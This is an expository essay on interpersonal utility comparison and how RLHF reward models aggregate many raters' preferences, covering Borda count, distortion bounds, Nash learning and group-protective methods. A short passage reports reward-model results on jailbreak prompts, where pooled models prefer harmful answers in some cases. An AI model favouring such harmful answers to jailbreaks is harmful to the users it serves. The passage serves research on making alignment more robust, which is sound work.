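Ng (1997) argues that economists should pay more attention to happiness and less to preferences alone, and that they should accept cardinal utility and comparisons between people. If Anna and Ben both rate their evening 6 out of 10 on a pleasure scale, comparing them requires assuming that a 6 feels the same to both. Even if it does, they may not have the same amount at stake, because the scale measures how good they feel and they may care about other things. Ben could be saving for his daughter's school trip, which matters more to him than how he feels tonight.

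In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest difference a person can notice as a unit. Suppose Anna can notice a temperature change as small as half a degree, and Ben can notice a change in the heating bill as small as £2. If an evening's heating raises the temperature by 4 degrees and costs £6, Anna gains eight noticeable steps and Ben loses three.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) points out that the usual case against comparing utilities assumes that indifference is transitive. Anna's isn't, because several temperature differences that she can't feel may add up to one that she can. The points at which she starts to notice a difference make her utility function almost unique. The paper proves that a weak condition on the group's preferences then leads to a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is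 the inverse of their just-noticeable difference. A later version, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), argues that ordinary consumer choices provide all the necessary data.

To see how a weak condition can have this effect, suppose the group approves any change that someone notices as an improvement and nobody notices as a loss. It then approves a change that gives Anna slightly more than one step and takes slightly less than one from Ben. After ten such changes, Ben has lost almost ten steps, which he can certainly notice, but if the group's preferences are transitive, it must still approve the total change. The same reasoning works with Anna and Ben reversed, so a step has to count equally for both. Anyone who thinks that unnoticed losses matter can reject the condition.

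The unit measures how finely people can tell things apart, which may not reflect how much they care. If Anna learned to detect differences of a quarter of a degree, her gain would double to 16 steps even if she enjoyed the warmth no more than before. *Welfare economics* uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, so a better sense of temperature wouldn't by itself add steps. But we would still have to assume that the smallest perceptible increase in happiness is worth the same to everyone.

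Money is easier to measure than utility. Friedman's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes how the economist Alfred Marshall used an "economic improvement" as an imperfect stand-in for an increase in total utility. But paying the same amount can mean giving up more for one person than for another. Suppose Anna would pay £4 for a warm evening and Ben would pay £4 to avoid one. If Ben has £20 to last the week and Anna has £500, Ben is probably offering the greater sacrifice. List notes that people's incomes are easy enough to compare, but may not be what matters morally.

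### A common unit without a common feeling

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit outside people's minds. They start with a "virtual commodity", a family of transformations that change one state of society into another. φₜ(x) is the state reached by adding t units of the commodity to state x. Adding zero units changes nothing, and adding t units followed by s more is the same as adding t + s at once. The commodity could be an ordinary good such as bread, or something like an equal percentage increase in the consumption of every good.

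A virtual commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

whenever it is possible to add t units. Caradonna and Raines define people's utilities as comparable if a single virtual commodity is a unit for all of them.

In their first example, everyone has a quasilinear utility function over two goods, meaning one of the form v(x₂) + x₁. The function v may differ between people, but an extra unit of the first good always adds 1 to everyone's utility. Suppose Anna and Ben have a joint bank account. The first good is the money in it, and the second is the temperature of their house. Going from 17 to 20 degrees adds 5 to Anna's v and 2 to Ben's, and costs the account £3. Anna therefore gains 2 and Ben loses 1. Her gain and his loss are in the same unit, because another pound in the account adds 1 to each person's utility.

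We can define the commodity without mentioning anyone's preferences, but it can serve as a person's unit only if they want more of it and adding the same amount to two states never changes which one they prefer. If Ben became keener on a warm house as the account grew, pounds in the account would not be a unit for him. Some groups have no common unit. For example, if only the temperature can change, and Anna wants it higher while Ben wants it lower, there is no commodity that both want more of.

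Caradonna and Raines then prove that when people's utilities are comparable, a planner who meets the conditions of d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem, including independence and impartiality, must rank states by the sum of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers assumed that gains and losses are comparable, whereas Caradonna and Raines use the common unit to justify that assumption.

### Several units for the same people

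Harsanyi's weighted sum, the 0-to-1 rule and the Nash product are all sums of comparable utilities in different units. Suppose the energy supplier owes the household a rebate and offers to pay into the joint account either £50 or the result of a coin toss between £100 and nothing. On a scale where nothing is worth 0 and £100 is worth 1, £50 is worth 0.8 to Anna and 0.3 to Ben. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so Anna prefers the £50 and Ben prefers the coin toss.

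One possible virtual commodity is a shift of probability from "nothing" to "£100". A shift of a given size raises both people's expected utilities by the same amount on the 0-to-1 scale, so using it as the unit gives the 0-to-1 rule. Another is a shift of probability from "nothing" to "£50". This raises Anna's expected utility by 0.8 for every 0.3 it raises Ben's, so measuring both in this unit requires dividing her utilities by 0.8 and his by 0.3. Each choice of shift produces a weighted sum of expected utilities and determines the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

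A different kind of commodity multiplies the probability of every prize above the worst by the same factor, eᵗ. This multiplies each person's expected utility by eᵗ and so adds t to its logarithm. These logarithms are then the comparable utilities. Ranking lotteries by their sum is the same as ranking them by the product of people's expected utilities, which is the Nash product with the worst prize as the fallback.

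| What adding the commodity does | Total for £50 | Total for the coin toss | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from nothing to £100 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0-to-1 rule |
| Moves probability from nothing to £50 | 2.00 | 2.29 | Weighted sum |
| Moves probability from £50 to £100 | 4.43 | 3.21 | Weighted sum |
| Multiplies the probability of each prize above nothing | −1.43 | −1.39 | Nash product |

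(Strictly, the theory covers only lotteries that give every prize some chance, but a tiny chance would barely change these totals.)

The assistant should take the £50 according to two of these units and the coin toss according to the other two. All four qualify as common units for Anna and Ben. Caradonna and Raines prove that, in a sufficiently varied group, every common unit for expected-utility preferences shifts probability, multiplies it as in the last row, or combines the two. This excludes many ways of adding up utilities but leaves a range of units. They say that choosing among these requires further economic or normative considerations.

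Their tax example shows how much the choice can matter. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. One of the three affected households has twice the income of each of the others and spends 80% of it on the first good. If the unit is an equal percentage increase in consumption, taxing the first good does less harm, with a total loss of 0.65 compared with 0.88 for the second. Economists often instead use "money metric" utility, which is the income a household would need at fixed prices to be equally well off. By that measure, taxing the second good does less harm, with a total loss of 1.31 compared with 1.55 for the first, largely because the richer household's losses count for more.

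Caradonna and Raines show that these money metrics have no common unit, even though the metrics use the same fixed prices for everyone, and therefore call the sum of the metrics incoherent. But using the percentage unit also involves a judgement about distribution, since it treats a 1% cut in consumption as equally bad for rich and poor.

Caradonna and Raines ask only when a planner can consistently treat utilities as amounts of one thing. They do not claim that comparable utilities measure the satisfaction people actually feel. In any common unit, two people with the same preferences must have the same utility function, apart from an added constant. If one of them felt everything a thousand times more strongly, as Jevons imagined, the planner would still count their gains as equal.

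## Training AI systems on the judgements of many people

Developers who train language models on people's judgements face the same choice of unit, but they rarely make it explicitly. They ask many people which of two answers is better and fit one scoring function to all the judgements. The fitting procedure then determines how much weight each person's preferences get relative to other people's.

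### One score for everybody

Reinforcement learning from human feedback condenses the choices of many people, known as raters, into one reward model, which gives each answer a score r. According to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the standard method picks the scores that minimise the sum of

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

over all comparisons. This amounts to assuming that everybody has the same utility function and follows the exponential rule with b = 1, then finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The language model then trains on these scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

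The formula has no term for who made each comparison, so the method treats disagreement between two raters like the errors of a single inconsistent person.

Suppose a company trains a heating assistant to advise people on cold nights. Answer A is "turn the heating off" and answer B is "leave it on". Two thirds of the raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility because it lowers their bill. The other third suffer in the cold and prefer B by 5 units. If we can compare units across raters, B is better by (5 − 2)/3 = 1 on average. But the raters' choices between A and B may favour either answer, depending on how noisy the raters are.

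| Raters' consistency | Share choosing A | Fitted score of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| b = 1 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| b = 3 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| No errors | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The result switches from B to A as b rises past about 1.09. Noisy ratings favour B, because people with a weak preference make more errors than people with a strong one. But strengthening a preference soon stops having much effect. At b = 1, a rater who prefers B by 5 already chooses it 99.3% of the time, so preferring it by 50 would make almost no difference.

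Further training can exaggerate a small lead. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, the ideal result of training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(c · r(y)),

where c is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, and the raters have b = 3. With c = 1, the trained model gives A 64% of the time, which matches the raters' choices. With c = 10, it gives A 99.6% of the time, and the third of raters who suffer in the cold almost never see the answer they need.

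### Comparisons as votes

With more than two answers, the pooled comparisons work like a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score.

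This is because the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal to its actual one. The actual win rate is the Borda score, and the predicted one rises with r, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

Suppose we add a third answer, C, "set a timer". Without making any errors, 60% of raters rank A above C above B, and 40% rank C above B above A. A beats each alternative by 60% to 40%, so its Borda score is 0.6. C gets 40% against A and 100% against B, for a score of 0.7. C therefore scores highest, even though most raters prefer A. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours compromises that few people object to. Critics have long complained that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

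Borda count also puts different raters' utilities on one scale. When raters make no errors, it replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the proportion of answers she ranks below it, so moving up one place counts the same for a rater who would avoid a painful night as for one who would save a few pence.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that asks its users whether they want information about a grant for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the spread of opinion around the average is the same for every answer and meets some conditions on its form. But no method can guarantee the right ranking from comparisons alone,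 even with unlimited data. Suppose two thirds of raters choose A over B, and none makes an error. Average utility favours A if everyone's preference has a strength of 1, but favours B if the minority's preferences have a strength of 5 instead, and the raters' comparisons are the same in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to strong feelings could also be dangerous, because it would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

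Raters can gain by lying, too. If the 60% who want A pretend to rank C last, C's score drops to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, with random dictatorship as its main example. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows their preferences, so nobody gains by misreporting.

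The result also depends on which answers the developers include. Without B, A would beat C by 60% to 40%. Suppose B is a clumsy paraphrase of C that everybody ranks immediately below C. The rankings are the same as before, so adding a worse copy of C makes C win. Language models produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it, but someone has to define similarity.

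Pooling can also hide disagreements that come from giving raters different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. A model trained on both sets, without labels to distinguish them, scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

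They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by their average score put the harmful one ahead 32.1% of the time. Ranking them by a score near the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4%, and the model judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts just as accurately. This handles disagreement cautiously, but it penalises any answer that some raters would score very low, even if most raters need it.

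### When the fitted model contradicts everyone

Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because they have to generalise to answers nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that for the standard loss and a wide class of similar ones, the best-fitting model can rank answer A below answer B even when every rater prefers A.

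Suppose an answer has two features, the degrees of extra heating it recommends and the clarity of its writing. For 60% of raters, utility is degrees plus clarity. For the other 40%, it is half the clarity minus the degrees, so all raters like clear writing. They compare three answers. The first recommends 0 degrees and has a clarity score of 0, the second recommends 1 degree and scores 1, and the third recommends 2 degrees and scores 1.

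Each comparison splits 60 to 40 in favour of more heating. The best fit scores the three answers at about 0, 0.27 and 0.54, which requires a weight of 0.27 on degrees and zero on clarity. Every rater prefers a new answer with 0.9 degrees and a clarity of 1.2 to the one with 1 degree and a clarity of 1, but the model scores the new answer lower, at 0.24 against 0.27. Ge and colleagues start their proof from three answers arranged like these, then add others so that the failure occurs among answers the raters have compared.

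The same methods fail a second condition, that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some choice of feature weights would produce it, the fitted model should produce it too. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that meets this condition and never reverses a unanimous preference. It builds on Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues report that others have shown that more flexible reward models can also reverse unanimous preferences.

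*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as obvious that the final ranking should respect both unanimous and majority preferences. The case for respecting majority preferences is weaker than the case for respecting unanimous ones, because even when raters make no errors, respecting the majority in the opening example means telling everyone to turn off the heating, although leaving it on has higher average utility.

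### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the policy that training produces. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the exponential rule with the same b.

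To put the opening example on this scale, we divide the utilities by 5 and make each rater's less preferred answer worth 0. B then has an average utility of 0.33 and A has 0.13. If training selects A, users get an average utility 2.5 times lower than B would have given them.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(b) = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

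when there are many possible answers. The proof uses a population whose comparisons conceal the best answer. Take b = 5, and suppose about 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, so no method can do better than guess which answer is special. But its average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. As the majority's small preference shrinks further, with the group sizes adjusted to keep the splits even, the ratio approaches D(5), or about 2.53.

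Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, achieves this bound exactly. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, a pooled reward model has a distortion of at most D(b)², and of at least about b when b is large.

| b | Nash learning, and the limit for any method | Upper bound for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

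More consistent raters make these guarantees worse, because their choices contain less information about how strongly they feel.

With the penalty, the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially with b. Suppose raters mostly compare two answers, A and B, with a third, C, which nearly everyone likes best but the original model hardly ever gives. A small minority loves B, so B loses to C slightly less often than A does and gets a higher score. The penalty keeps the model from moving far enough towards C, so training favours B, even though A would give users far more utility on average.

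In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the original model gives. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Without this mismatch, pooled training that limits how extreme the scores can become has a distortion proportional to b, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Oko and colleagues conclude that users' diversity alone does not usually make the method fail. This weakens the case against pooled training if developers collect comparisons of answers the model is likely to give.

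All these bounds assume that users' utilities share a scale and that everyone has the same b. Distortion measures loss relative to average utility, which is meaningless without a justification for these assumptions.

### Contests between answers

Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average over raters, against those of any other policy, without giving each answer an overall score. The name refers to John Nash's concept of an equilibrium in games, not to his bargaining rule. In practice, developers approach the equilibrium by training a model against its own earlier versions.

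If one answer beats every other by a majority, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the example with the timer, it would give A, because A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time.

Its guarantee on average utility follows from the shape of the exponential rule. For utilities between 0 and 1, a rater's preference for x over y satisfies

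P(x over y) − ½ ≤ (b/4)·u(x) − (σ(b) − ½)·u(y),

where σ(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over raters and answers therefore gives (b/4)·(Nash policy's utility) ≥ (σ(b) − ½)·(highest utility), and the ratio of the two coefficients is D(b).

That guarantee covers the worst case, but Nash learning can still neglect a minority. If two thirds of raters prefer A to B and no rater makes errors, it always outputs A, however much the other third suffers.

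Developers could instead choose a voting rule directly. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how AI systems handle diverse feedback. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) construct training losses whose best fit follows either Copeland's rule or Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise judgements. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that Copeland's rule comes close to the best non-random rule, both when utilities are arbitrary and when they reflect distances between voters and options.

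Some developers already use a rule of this kind, perhaps without realising it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take the majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority as noise. Fitting a reward model to these labels follows Copeland's rule. In the opening example with b = 3, the label is "A", and the training data omit the 36% of choices that favoured B.

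### Protecting groups

Another approach divides raters into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their choices, and fits a reward model to each group. MaxMin-RLHF then trains the language model to make the lowest of the groups' scores as high as possible.

Any rule that gives priority to the worst off, including this one, needs levels of utility to be comparable between groups, but comparisons between answers determine only differences between scores. Suppose separate reward models correctly learn that the first group prefers A by 1 and the second prefers B by 5. If B scores 0 in both groups, the lowest score is −5 for A and 0 for B, so the method selects B. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores leaves their difference unchanged, but the method then selects A. Measuring how much each group loses relative to its favourite answer would avoid this, since the second group loses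 5 under A and the first loses only 1 under B, with or without the added 10. This requires gains and losses to be comparable between groups, and the method makes them comparable by assuming that both groups have the same b.

The developers must also decide how much priority the worst-off group should have. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use a family of rules that rank outcomes by

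W = (average of u^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1, this is average utility. As q approaches 0, it ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, and as q approaches minus infinity, it depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. They tie when q = 1, and the first ranks higher for any lower q.

A developer cannot tell from one comparison per person which of these situations applies. A 50–50 split might mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. Asking each person twice helps, because indifferent people would often contradict themselves, while people with strong preferences would not. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed.

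A system that knows something about each user can give different users different answers. Suppose half the users assign a utility of 1 to A and 0 to B, and the other half do the reverse. Any policy that is the same for everyone has an average utility of 0.5, but giving each user their favourite achieves 1. But groups often overlap. A user may both have a low income and suffer in the cold, and a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each.

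*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method for learning one policy for all the groups. With enough data, the policy's distortion in each group is at most D(b), measured against the best policy for that group. If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the distortion in that group approaches 1, which means no loss.

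One experiment tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. It used one simulated comparison per person for training and ratings kept out of training to measure how satisfied people were with the result. In the group that did worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups. A second experiment, on six answers to one question, used ratings generated by a language model. Both experiments were small. Developers also have to list the groups in advance, so a minority they overlook gets no guarantee of its own. The method doesn't help when everyone must have the same outcome, as with the temperature of a shared house.

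### When predictions come true

Pooled comparisons also mix what people want with what they believe. A rater might prefer "turn the heating off" because she thinks pipes never freeze, and her choice counts as much as anyone else's.

Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning concerns an agent that serves people with different beliefs. Its policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person, by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for someone else by theirs. For Anna and Ben, such a policy maximises

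w₁·E₁[u₁] + w₂·E₂[u₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where each expected value uses that person's own probabilities. The terms for a particular history h are w₁·P₁(h)·u₁(h) + w₂·P₂(h)·u₂(h). Once h has happened, the agent therefore acts as if each person's weight were their original weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what it has observed.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 90% chance of frost each night, whatever happened the night before, and Ben thinks the chance is 10%. Their preferences start with equal weight. After one frosty night, Anna's preferences count nine times as much as Ben's, and after two, 81 times as much. If there had been no frost, Ben would have gained the same advantage.

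Both would agree to this in advance, because each expects to be right. It is like their bet on who would pay the heating bill, except that the stake is future influence over the house. But Ben has lost almost all his influence because he was wrong about the weather, even though money matters as much to him as before. The agent could avoid this by keeping the weights fixed and using its own forecast, but both residents might then sometimes prefer a different policy.

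### Norms instead of aggregate preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's combined preferences are the wrong target. What people say they prefer may not reflect their welfare or what would be acceptable to others. Optimising combined preferences is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport what they prefer. The usual training methods also treat judgements about a particular norm as overall preferences. For example, a rater told to pick the more harmless of two answers might want the other one for herself.

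They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, and that the system follow those standards. Residents might agree that a heating assistant must keep an ill person's bedroom above 18 degrees, warn them before an expensive night, and otherwise let them choose the temperature on alternate days. People can accept such rules without agreeing on how much a degree is worth, and the assistant can follow them without adding up anyone's utilities.

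One reply is that writing down norms moves the problem to a different level. Halpern and colleagues make this point about Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles. Choosing the principles already involves combining people's preferences, and someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict. The outcome of a negotiation also depends on what happens if it fails, so a resident who owns the boiler can hold out for better terms than a lodger can.

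Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that agreement makes values commensurable, and some norms avoid the need to compare them. For example, if Anna and Ben alternate days, they get equal turns whatever their utilities. But if Ben's turn falls on the coldest night of the year, Anna may ask to swap, and the residents then need either another rule or a judgement about which of them has more at stake.
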